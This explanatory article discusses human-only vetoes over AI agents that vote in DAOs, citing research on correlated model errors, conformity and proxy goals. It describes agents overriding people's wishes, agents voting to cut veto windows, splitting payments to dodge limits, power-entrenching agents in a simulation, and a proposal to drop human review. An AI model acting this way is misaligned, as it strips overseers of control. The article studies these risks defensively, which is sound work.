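# The human-only veto over AI agents in collective decisions

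## What a human-only veto is

A human-only veto is a power that only verified humans can use to block a collective decision. It suits groups in which AI agents propose and vote alongside people, or in their place. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as proposing or voting, without a person choosing each one. The agents can still make most of the group's decisions, but they cannot cast the veto or take it away.

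### Eighty agents and twenty people

Suppose a group has a shared fund and a hundred voting members, eighty AI agents and twenty people. One agent proposes a payment from the fund. All eighty agents and four of the people vote yes, and the other sixteen people object. Whether the payment goes out depends on how the group counts the votes.

With one vote each, the payment passes by 84 to 16. The agents' eighty votes form an agentic consensus, an outcome that AI agents agree on by voting or discussion. Those votes would have passed the payment even if all twenty people had voted no.

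The group could instead cap the agents' share of the vote. At a cap of one half, the eighty agents together weigh as much as the twenty people, so their votes count as 20 and the payment still passes, 24 to 16. At one third, they count as 10 and the payment fails, 14 to 16. A cap of three eighths produces a tie at 16, but only for this split of votes. If twelve people had objected rather than sixteen, the payment would have passed under the one-third cap, 18 to 12, against the wishes of most of the people. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) define a cap of this kind in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers keep in common), and report that no current DAO enforces one. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, runs its votes and funds through programs on a blockchain.

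Under a rule of prior human approval, the fund can't make a payment until a majority of the twenty people, at least eleven, have voted for it. Only four have voted for this payment, so it fails.

A human-only veto runs in the opposite order. The vote of 84 to 16 stands, and the payment goes into a queue. A veto window then opens, the time between a decision and its execution when people can still block it. If at least eleven of the twenty people object before the window closes, the payment is cancelled. Sixteen object, so the money stays where it is. The state of affairs that continues when a block succeeds is called the status quo.

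| Rule | Count in the example | Result | Result if no person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 84 for, 16 against | Passes | Passes, 80 to 0 |
| Agents capped at half the vote | 24 for, 16 against | Passes | Passes, 20 to 0 |
| Agents capped at a third of the vote | 14 for, 16 against | Fails | Passes, 10 to 0 |
| Prior approval by 11 of 20 people | 4 approvals | Fails | Fails |
| Veto by 11 of 20 people | 16 objections | Fails | Passes |

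### Approval, shutdown and extra votes

Approval and the veto give the same result when everybody votes. They differ when people don't vote, because silence counts as a no under approval and as a yes under a veto. If only nine of the sixteen objectors had opened the notice in time, the veto would have fallen two votes short and the payment would have gone out. Prior approval would have blocked the payment even if nobody had voted. In exchange for this risk, the veto saves the group time. If its agents pass two hundred proposals a month, approval requires two hundred human votes, most of them on proposals nobody objects to. A veto requires a human vote only when people object, although somebody still has to read the list of proposals.

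Taiko DAO uses a rule of the second type. Holders of its token have ten days to veto a standard proposal, which passes unless the veto rate reaches 10%. At that threshold, two people out of the twenty could have stopped the payment. Taiko's veto is not human-only, however, because it belongs to whoever holds the tokens, and an agent can hold them as easily as a person can.

A veto can also only stop a proposal. If the sixteen objectors want to spend the money on something better, they have to propose it and win an ordinary vote, in which agents outnumber people four to one. And the agents can come back next week with a slightly different payment.

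The clearest working example of a purely negative power is the security council of ENS, a naming system for blockchain addresses. According to the ENS documentation, the council can cancel malicious proposals but cannot initiate proposals, vote on them or do anything else. Its power lapses after two years unless the DAO renews it, as it did in July 2026, when ENS (2026) described the council as having eight members and a limited veto they can use before a proposal takes effect. Because of these limits, somebody who captured the council could obstruct the DAO's business but could not use the council's power to pay themselves from the treasury. Here too, the power depends on cryptographic keys, and there is no test of whether a person is using them.

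A veto blocks a decision, which switching off the agents does not do. In the example, suppose the people switch off all eighty agents the moment the vote closes. The vote still stands at 84 to 16, and the program that runs the fund will still make the payment. Switching off the agents also stops everything else they were doing for the group, and the off-switch usually belongs to whoever operates the agent rather than to the group's members.

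Giving human votes extra weight comes closer, but the protection weakens as agents are added. The one-third cap in the example has the same effect as counting each person's vote eight times, which gives 112 votes for the payment and 128 against. If somebody then adds twenty more agents, which is cheap to do, and the multiplier stays at eight, the payment passes by 132 to 128. A veto that counts only people gives the same result however many agents there are. Extra weight also lets people pass proposals, which a veto cannot do. Twenty united people with eight votes each could push through a payment that every agent opposed.

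### The two conditions

A human-only veto requires a system that can recognize humans. One proposed tool is the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a human with only one such credential, without revealing who they are. The danger is that an agent, or someone who already has a credential, could control a credential that the system counts as a separate person. The technical literature calls this false human a sybil.

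False humans can do harm even by staying silent. Adding twelve of them to the register would bring it to thirty-two and raise the majority from eleven to seventeen. The sixteen real objectors would then be one short, and the payment would go out. If enough false humans objected to everything, nothing the group decided would ever take effect. Writers on the subject call protection against the first harm safety, meaning that false humans cannot change the status quo against the will of real people. They call protection against the second liveness, meaning that real people can still change the status quo.

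The system must check whether the person is the one acting as well as recognize them, because people lend their credentials to their agents. An action is human-backed if an agent took it and the system can link that agent to a verified person. It is human-present if the person took it themselves at that moment. If the sixteen objectors had told their agents to deal with all notices from the fund, the objections would have been human-backed, but agents would have decided whether to veto other agents.

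The veto also fails if agents can change the veto rule or the register of humans. If ordinary votes could change both, the agents could cut the veto window from ten days to ten minutes by the same 84 to 16 vote. The people would have ten days to notice and veto that change, but if they missed it, they would have only ten minutes to veto the next one.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) shows one way to lock such rules, in a design for an economy of agents that belong to many different owners. The agents write the working rules as programs on a blockchain, and ordinary software carries them out. Human judges oversee both legislation and execution but cannot start either. A chain of ownership ties every agent to a responsible human. The system rests on foundational programs that people wrote and only people can modify. People also set the minimum quorums and the thresholds for freezing activity,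 so agents control what work gets done but have no say over the rules used to judge them. The human role in AgentCity is wider than a veto, because it includes sanctions and rewards for the owners, but a veto also needs foundational rules that only people can modify.

### Why anyone would want one, and why some would not

A human-only veto is meant to guard against drift from human intent, a growing gap between what agents decide and what the people they act for, or affect, would choose. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, warns that if agents largely replace human activity there, people will keep little control. Agents confined to one DAO may miss changes outside it, and so may owners who trust their agents too much. The study adds that a malicious outsider can manipulate even a perfectly aligned agent, so building better agents would not fully solve the problem.

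*QOC DAO* (2025) presents the opposing case, laying out a staged path to a DAO that AI runs. At an earlier stage, people accept or override the AI's suggestion. At the last stage, the AI agents' combined evaluations become the decision, and no person reviews, changes or approves it. The paper argues that this allows quick decisions at scale, particularly where few people take part anyway. Low participation is a serious concern, since a veto does little except delay decisions when nobody turns up to use it.

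### The dispute of November 2026

The same disagreement, on a far larger scale, became public in November 2026 among the heads of the leading AI companies. They argued about whether superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) should ever make final decisions.

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, that some Anthropic employees have come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, people would have no good reason to keep control and might even be wrong to do so. Mills cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we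 really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also reported Amodei's view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills contrasted this with remarks from rival companies that did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman's colleague Dean Ball calls the belief in a coming handover the "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture in October, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this belief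 because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to "surrender human free will" and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating more of these tasks could save lives, but that some uses may need to slow or stop. He also accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

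The two camps sound much alike on the narrow question of who should govern. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes Amodei using the same phrase about handing governance to AI. Observers disagree about how far to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with his earlier public statements, but argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

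These remarks are about authority and don't specify a procedure. A human-only veto is one that might fit. It would let agents make many of the decisions while people kept the final power to block them. People who want humans to make the decisions themselves will find this too weak, while those who believe AI judges better will see a loss each time sixteen people block a payment that the agents were right about.

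Public statements of principle have not gone much further. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), whose signatories range from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, states that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." It calls for the authority to "override" AI systems and, separately, for an off-switch. Its organizers published a poll with it of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. An override could be a veto, but the declaration does not specify who would cast it or how many people it would take.

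The human-only veto has no single founding text or settled name. Parts of it appear in different projects, such as the cancelling power at ENS and the rules that agents cannot change in AgentCity. Vela Network's *Governance* explicitly describes a human-only veto. In its design, agents vote on day-to-day settings, and a council of verified humans, with one vote each, holds an emergency veto.

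## How agents reach agreement, and how it departs from what people want

In the example of the shared fund, all eighty agents voted for a payment that sixteen of the twenty people opposed. This can happen without a hacker or a faulty agent. Agents that run on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also copy one another when they discuss a decision, and a group can settle into a habit that none of its members started with. They may also all pursue a goal that is a poor stand-in for what people want. These causes can act together, but a remedy for one may not fix the others. For instance, voting before any discussion prevents copying but not shared mistakes.

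### Shared mistakes

People trust large majorities partly because of a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet set out in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For a vote on a proposal, "right" can mean whatever the people affected would choose if they looked into it themselves.

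Under those conditions, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p and q are each voter's chances of being right and wrong, and d is the margin in votes. If p is 0.7, a majority of 8 to 6 is right 84.5% of the time, and a majority of 800 to 200 is almost certainly right.

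Agents' errors are often not independent. Suppose the proposal in the example overstates the fund's balance, and the model behind all eighty agents tends to accept such figures without checking them. If one agent makes this mistake, so do the rest. Using different models may not help if every agent reads the same misleading page. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier work by Dietrich and List showing that when voters rely on a few imperfect sources, adding voters does not make the decision more reliable than those sources.

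The correlation between votes, written ρ (rho), measures how far errors coincide. It is 0 when one agent's error is no guide to another's, and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. The effective number of independent voters is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number of voters. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have that same variance.

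For 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, and 1,000 divided by 300.7 is about 3.3. Ten thousand agents would also count as 3.3, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. The eighty agents in the example would count as 3.2.

Correlated errors make a large majority much weaker evidence. If 1,000 agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is practically never wrong. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, uses a standard model of correlated voters, in which the chance of a correct vote varies from question to question but is the same for every voter. Under that model, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the majority of 1,000 agents is right about 77% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of three independent voters (78%). An 800-to-200 majority, which would almost certainly be right if errors were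 independent, is right only about 78% of the time, and a 950-to-50 majority about 94%.

The correlation between models' errors can be higher than 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

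People share errors too, but fewer. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters. The comparison somewhat favors people because the human majority also defined the correct answer.

Using better models may not stop agents from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. A group that upgrades its agents may see fewer mistakes, but the agents may have a larger share of them in common.

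A majority vote can discard a correct answer that some agents gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The formula can also underestimate how often all the models fail together, because it uses only the average correlation between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted, though the small number of problems makes this figure imprecise. In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found average error correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions, and combining models from different developers lowered them only slightly.

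All these tests used questions with a known answer. Agents' errors about what a group of people wants could be more alike or less.

### Copying during discussion

Agents that discuss a proposal before voting can point out each other's mistakes, but discussion can also mislead them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because models often switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading another model's reasoning.

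Agents that debate also get extra time to reconsider their answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of debate from the effect of reconsidering. They put 2,400 questions to three copies of the same model. In the debates, each copy read the others' answers between rounds, while in a control condition it reread only its own. They repeated this with three different models, all fairly small.

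After three rounds, debate was only about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the copies' first answers, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control. Some questions were then run for twelve rounds. On those where the copies had disagreed at first, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had worked alone.

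When three agents split two to one and later became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Many agents also switched before they had worked out any reasons. Batra and colleagues took agents that went on to change their answer and forced them to answer immediately after reading what the others wrote. Between 49% and 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. The arguments those agents later wrote are therefore a poor guide to why they switched, which is a problem for a person who reads the discussion to decide whether to veto the result.

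Larger groups have the same problem. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to thirty agents. On arithmetic word problems, thirty agents that reviewed only their own work produced the equivalent of about six different answers, while thirty that debated produced the equivalent of 1.8. On a hard multiple-choice test, thirty debating agents gave no more variety than one. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on how varied a team's answers could be. That is more encouraging than Kohli's result, in which a panel with one model from each developer was equivalent to only 1.93 independent voters.

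More capable models also conform, though not to everything. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each model to fill a blank in a sentence one hundred times to learn which words it chose most often. They then had it choose between two words, first alone and then after a message saying that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

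Ten such participants raised the share of the less popular word by 49 percentage points on average when the model had offered both words itself. The effect ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift was 30 points for a word that the model had never offered but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far from it in meaning. Five participants had almost as much influence as ten.

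The test covered only ten sentences, but it suggests that agents in a vote might refuse to join others in approving an absurd payment, yet give in to pressure when choosing between two plausible budgets. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that somebody could exploit this by moving a model through a series of small, plausible steps. A person who checks each proposal separately might find nothing worth vetoing.

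A unanimous vote after discussion can also overstate how far the agents agree. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), agents first answered factual questions correctly, and then three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. Across four models, the share of agents that switched to the wrong answer ranged from 8% to 90%. In three of the four models, the researchers found clear internal traces of the unstated fact behind the original answer in agents that had switched. For a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, that fact would be Spain.

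One model changed its answer 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer, and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it. A group that lets its agents talk could therefore record each agent's vote beforehand, keep it visible to that agent during the discussion, and show people the vote counts from before and after.

### Habits that no agent preferred

Agents can also agree on something that none of them favoured alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025). They put 24 copies of a model in a group, paired them at random and asked each to pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games, and its instructions did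 not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one name by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer.

Some names won far more often than others. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically no different from a coin toss. The choice was still even in its second game, but by the third it chose M 56.3% of the time.

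The bias came from how agents reacted to their past games. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each match on M then made M more likely in later games, until the whole group used it. Testing the agents individually before they interacted would have revealed no worrying preference.

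After a group had settled on a name, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other one and counted how many it took to switch the whole group. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had chosen. In the group of eighty agents, that would be two to fifty-four agents. In one case the group abandoned the weaker name without any added agents. An earlier experiment with people had put the threshold at about 25%.

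The experiment was quite different from a vote on a payment, because the letters had no consequences and neither was better than the other. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But agents that vote on similar proposals every week also build up a record of what the others accepted. They could form a habit of renewing every contract in the same way, although the experiment did not test that.

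### A goal that stands in for people's wishes

People's wishes are hard to write down, so a designer gives an agent a goal that is easier to state, such as growth, and the agent votes for whatever seems to serve it. Nobody notices the substitution while growth and the members' wishes lead to the same vote. When they conflict, perhaps over a profitable deal with a partner the members distrust, the agent votes for growth, and so do all the other agents with the same goal. They can agree this way without making a mistake or copying one another.

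In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gave an instruction of this kind to a voting agent built on a small OpenAI model. They ran the agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, it read the text, the forum discussion, the voting record and market data, and then had to choose the option that would maximize the organization's long-term growth.

The agent's choice matched the real outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter who had taken part in at least five votes. It still matched 91.7% of outcomes when it had only the information available before voting began, so it was not simply copying the running count. But most of the votes were lopsided, with the winning option holding 94% of the voting power on average, so the agent could score well by making the obvious choice. On 156 contested proposals, where the winner had no more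 than 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time.

Even a perfect match would not show that the agent voted as most members wanted, because these DAOs count tokens rather than people. Suppose two members of a DAO hold 32 tokens each and the other eighteen hold two each. If the two large holders vote for a proposal and everyone else votes against it, it passes by 64 to 36, and an agent that voted yes would match the outcome but disagree with eighteen of the twenty members.

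The two measures differed in practice. On the contested proposals, the agent's choice agreed with an average of 66.8% of the voters but only 45.3% of the voting power. An agent can therefore lose marks for siding with most of the voters. Counts of voters also differ from counts of people, because the records list blockchain addresses, of which one person can have several, and leave out everyone who did not vote, often more than 90% of members.

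Capponi and colleagues also checked token prices in the three days after each vote. For two-option proposals that called for a change, prices rose after 45.9% of the decisions the agent backed and 45.7% of those the DAOs made. They took this as a sign that the agent's choices made economic sense. But the agent had agreed with nearly all of the DAOs' decisions, so the two figures were bound to be close, and prices over three days are weak evidence of long-term growth.

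Agents might also pursue power for themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small state with seventeen AI agents and scored the agents' speeches and bills for attempts to entrench their own power. The score was 1.85 under weak rules and fell to 0.45 when the researchers added a charter of principles and an AI mediator. But the researchers had written hidden agendas for the agents, and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters." The experiment suggests that rules can restrain such aims, but it doesn't show that agents develop them unprompted.

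### A thousand agents or ten people

Event Horizon, a project that gives ordinary users a share in a pool of votes in Arbitrum DAO, has made the opposite case on the Arbitrum forum. It argues that people want a say but will not do the work of voting, which can mean reading dozens of comments, sitting through hours of calls and signing votes twice. So it gives each user an agent. The user tells the agent what they want in conversation, and the agent votes and reports back. Users can still decide a vote themselves by instructing the agent. More than 120 agents appeared in the first couple of weeks, and turnout in the pool rose from about 30 to over 100.

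Event Horizon uses "accuracy" to mean how often an agent votes as its user would have. It considers 1,000 agents that represent 1,000 users with 95% accuracy "clearly superior" to ten people who represent themselves perfectly. It argues that there is "no inherent virtue in human action itself" if the agent does what the person would have done.

Event Horizon's claim holds if 520 of the 1,000 users oppose a proposal, 480 support it, and the agents' errors are independent. About fifty agents then vote the wrong way, but most of their errors cancel out because they occur in both directions. The expected result is 518 against and 482 in favour, and the agents reach the users' decision about 99% of the time. Ten users drawn at random reach it 55% of the time, if a tie counts as half.

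The agents' errors may also coincide. Correlation between errors matters here, rather than correlation between votes, because agents should vote alike when their users agree. In the extreme case, every agent is wrong on the same one proposal in twenty and right on the rest. Each agent is still 95% accurate, but the group gets 5% of its decisions wrong, however large the majority of users who wanted the opposite result.

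Errors can also favour one side. Suppose that on every proposal fifty agents wrongly vote in favour, perhaps because of an instruction to pursue growth. The 520 votes against become 470, and the proposal passes. Fifty such errors will overturn any majority smaller than 550 to 450 against a proposal.

The table shows how often each group would reach the decision that all 1,000 users would have made.

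| Users against and for | Ten random users | Agents, independent errors | Agents, all wrong together | Agents, fifty errors in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 to 480 | 55% | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| 800 to 200 | 98% | Almost 100% | 95% | 100% |

On a close vote, a thousand agents that all make the same errors do much better than ten random users. They do worse than the ten users when 80% of users are opposed, the same proportion as among the twenty people in the shared-fund example. A veto is most needed for those proposals, and adding more agents would not reduce the 5% of cases in which all the agents are wrong.

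Real agents would probably fall between these extremes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average number of wrong votes would stay at fifty, but the standard deviation would rise from about 7 to about 120. Most proposals would get few wrong votes, and some would get hundreds. Event Horizon runs all the agents through one service, which makes shared errors more likely, although each agent has its own persona and its own user's instructions.

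The 95% figure is also an illustration, not a measurement. Event Horizon plans to ask users after votes whether their agents got it right, and it treats continued use as a sign of satisfaction. But users who have forgotten about their agents also count as continuing to use them. A stricter test would have users vote on a sample of proposals before seeing their agents' choices. It would need to record how often the agents were wrong, on which proposals, and in which direction.

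## Where the veto sits in the decision procedure

In the shared fund, people can stop the payment only between the vote and the transfer of the money. A group could put the veto earlier or later. The timing affects how much people have to read, how much they know when they object, and how much damage they can still prevent.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose an agent proposes that the fund pay a contractor $50,000. Before anyone votes, the program that accepts proposals can check this one against limits that people set in advance. If they capped payments at $20,000, the program blocks the proposal. A limit like this works even when nobody is available to review proposals, but it stops only what people anticipated. The agent could get around it by splitting the request into two payments of $20,000 and one of $10,000.

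The group could also require a person to sponsor each proposal. Sponsors have to read every proposal, including those that would have lost the vote. If agents submit a thousand proposals a month and pass two hundred, sponsors read five times as many proposals as people who review only those that pass.

People could suspend the count while the agents vote, for example if dozens of ballots look identical. Once the vote closes, the payment enters the queue and the veto window opens. People can then see the result and need to read only the proposals that passed, and the money is still in the fund. ENS and Taiko DAO both place their vetoes at this stage.

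The queue protects the fund only if the program that makes payments can't skip it. If people object on a forum and the program pays anyway, their objections are only advisory. The Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal* addresses a similar gap in Optimism, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. It would move key powers out of informal procedures and into the program that runs the network's votes.

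After execution begins, people can still freeze a payment that goes out in stages. If the contractor gets $10,000 a month for five months, a freeze after two months saves $30,000. A single transfer finishes in seconds, and after that people can only ask for the money back or penalize whoever owns the agent.

The table lists the shared fund's design choices other than the position of the veto, with an alternative for each.

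| Choice | In the shared fund | A different choice and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | The twenty verified people | Anyone who holds the fund's tokens, which lets agents object too |
| How many must object | Eleven of the twenty | Four of the twenty, which makes bad payments easier to stop and good ones easier to obstruct |
| How long the window lasts | Ten days | Two days, which speeds up payments but shuts out people who are away for the weekend |
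| What silence means | Consent | Refusal, which turns the veto into prior approval |
| Which decisions the veto covers | Every payment and rule change | Only payments above $5,000, which cuts the reading but lets small payments add up |
| Who can amend the rule | The people alone | A majority of all members, which lets the eighty agents abolish the veto |

### Vetoes built for other reasons

Optimism and Lido, a service for depositing ether (Ethereum's currency), both have vetoes because their designers worried that the people who run a network may want different things from the people who rely on it. The designers did not aim these vetoes at AI.

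Optimism has a Token House, where delegates vote with the network's tokens, and a Citizens' House, where each member has one vote. According to Optimism's *Introducing improvements to the Protocol Upgrade process*, a Developer Advisory Board elected by both houses has approved upgrades to the network's software since August 2025. After the board approves an upgrade, delegates and Citizens have a week to veto it. They can also overturn the board's decision to reject an upgrade.

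Not voting counts as consent. The Optimism Foundation tells members to vote on an upgrade only if they want to veto it. On the voting site, Optimism has set the veto threshold at 17% for upgrades that go to both houses and at 20% for another proposal that passes unless voters block it. If the shared fund used the 17% threshold, four of its twenty people could stop the payment.

How hard a proposal is to veto depends on what the threshold is a percentage of. A superseded rulebook, Optimism's *[OLD] Operating Manual v0.3.8*, set the veto threshold as a percentage of all the tokens that could vote, not just the votes cast, so token holders who didn't vote made a proposal harder to block. The current figures may have changed, because Optimism posted another update to the manual on its forum in July 2026.

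Lido's Dual Governance protects depositors mainly by letting them leave. Lido uses its customers' ether to help secure the Ethereum network and gives them a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, run the service, so they make decisions about other people's money. Under rules introduced in 2025, depositors who object to a decision can lock up their stETH. Once they have locked up 1% of all stETH, LDO holders' decisions must wait at least five days, and as long as 45 if more depositors join. At 10%, no decision can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their ether, after which it can go ahead.

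Of the two, the Citizens' House comes closer to requiring that its members be human, because individuals join it as people and have one vote each. The requirement isn't strict, because apps and whole blockchains have also had seats since 2025, and the delegates who share the veto may be AI agents. Optimism justifies the Citizens' veto by appealing to the interests of those who rely on the network.

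Lido lets people object to a decision if it affects them, and it uses holding stETH as the test for that. An agent that manages somebody's savings can therefore object as easily as a person can, while somebody who would suffer from the decision but holds no stETH cannot object.

### Vela's three chambers

Vela Network has three chambers and reserves its emergency veto for the Citizens' Council, which is made up of verified people. The council can also override settings that affect safety. The Contributor House adjusts everyday settings and approves technical upgrades. Both agents and people can sit in this house once they have a record of work for the network, and their votes depend on how many tokens they have deposited and on their recent reputation. The Token House controls the treasury, with one vote per token.

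The Token House would vote on the $50,000 payment, since the money comes out of the treasury. Vela's outline doesn't stop agents from holding tokens, so they could approve the payment and leave the council to decide whether it was an emergency. The outline doesn't define an emergency. It also omits how many votes a veto needs, how long the council has to cast it and who can change the council's powers, which are half of the choices in the table.

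Vela Network's *Why First-Class Agents Matter* argues that agents should have a vote because they do the work. Its agents earn income, build reputations and vote so that human and machine contributions stand on "the same economic footing". Weighting votes by reputation is also supposed to dilute the power of rich token holders and deter fake agents. But an agent can be good at its tasks without knowing what the people affected want. One operator could also gain a large share of the votes by running a thousand capable agents that each earn a good reputation.

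Everyone who votes in Vela's DAO must run at least one agent. That could make it hard to tell whether a council member or their agent cast a veto.

The council does not appear to have ever voted. Vela Network's *Phased Implementation & Evolution* lists a test network for the third quarter of 2025 and the main network for the first quarter of 2026. Vela's *Roll‑Out Horizon* places the DAO in the later phase. There is no public sign that the main network launched, and the only account of the project seems to be its own documentation. Vela's veto is therefore a proposal, with no record of how people would use it.

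### AgentCity's lawmakers and judges

AgentCity, a design Ruan and Zhang published in April 2026, gives people power both before any agent votes, through its basic rules, and afterwards, through a panel that can freeze what the agents do. It has three layers of rules, and agents can't change the top two. The top layer sets the economy's purpose, its hard limits and the terms on which agents take part. The middle layer sets the procedures for making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes. Agents write only the bottom layer, which consists of contracts for particular jobs, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard.

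The contractor's job would first need five agents as sponsors to become law. An official agent then publishes performance data, and the voting agents take a straw poll to record their views before they can copy one another. They then hold up to three rounds of discussion, speaking in random order.

At least 60% of the agents must take part in the final vote. Each has one vote and ranks all the options. The Copeland method then compares every pair of options, and the option that wins the most comparisons wins the vote.

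Suppose the eighty agents in the shared fund have to choose between paying the contractor in full, paying half and paying nothing:

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | Full, half, nothing |
| 25 | Nothing, half, full |
| 20 | Half, nothing, full |

If each agent named only its favourite, full payment would win with 35 votes. But 45 agents prefer half payment to full, and 55 prefer half to nothing, so half payment beats both alternatives. If options tie, the one whose worst defeat was narrowest wins.

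Ruan and Zhang chose this method because it is harder to manipulate than a count of favourites, but it doesn't help when agents share a mistake. If they all overestimate the contractor's work, full payment will rank first under any method.

After the vote, software checks the winning proposal against rules people wrote, such as those on budgets. Another official agent turns the proposal into a contract by filling in a template, and software confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved. None of these steps gives people a set period to object. They have to act through the panel, which mostly depends on something raising an alarm.

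### Looking for blocs

Some alarms come from the agents' rankings. AgentCity compares two agents' rankings at a time using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation. For each pair of options, it checks whether both agents put them in the same order. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Five options make ten pairs, so two agents that disagree on only one pair have a tau of (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The system also measures how much the agents' top choices overlap. It flags agents that are too similar and delays a proposal if a suspected bloc holds a critical share of the votes.

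The test works better with more options. Unrelated rankings have an average tau of 0. Ruan and Zhang calculate that identical rankings are more than six standard deviations above that average when there are twenty options, but only about 2.4 when there are five. Five options can be ordered in only 120 ways, so if eighty agents ranked them at random, about 26 of the 3,160 pairs would match exactly. Five agents with the same ranking would be a much rarer coincidence, so the system would do better to look for larger groups than for pairs.

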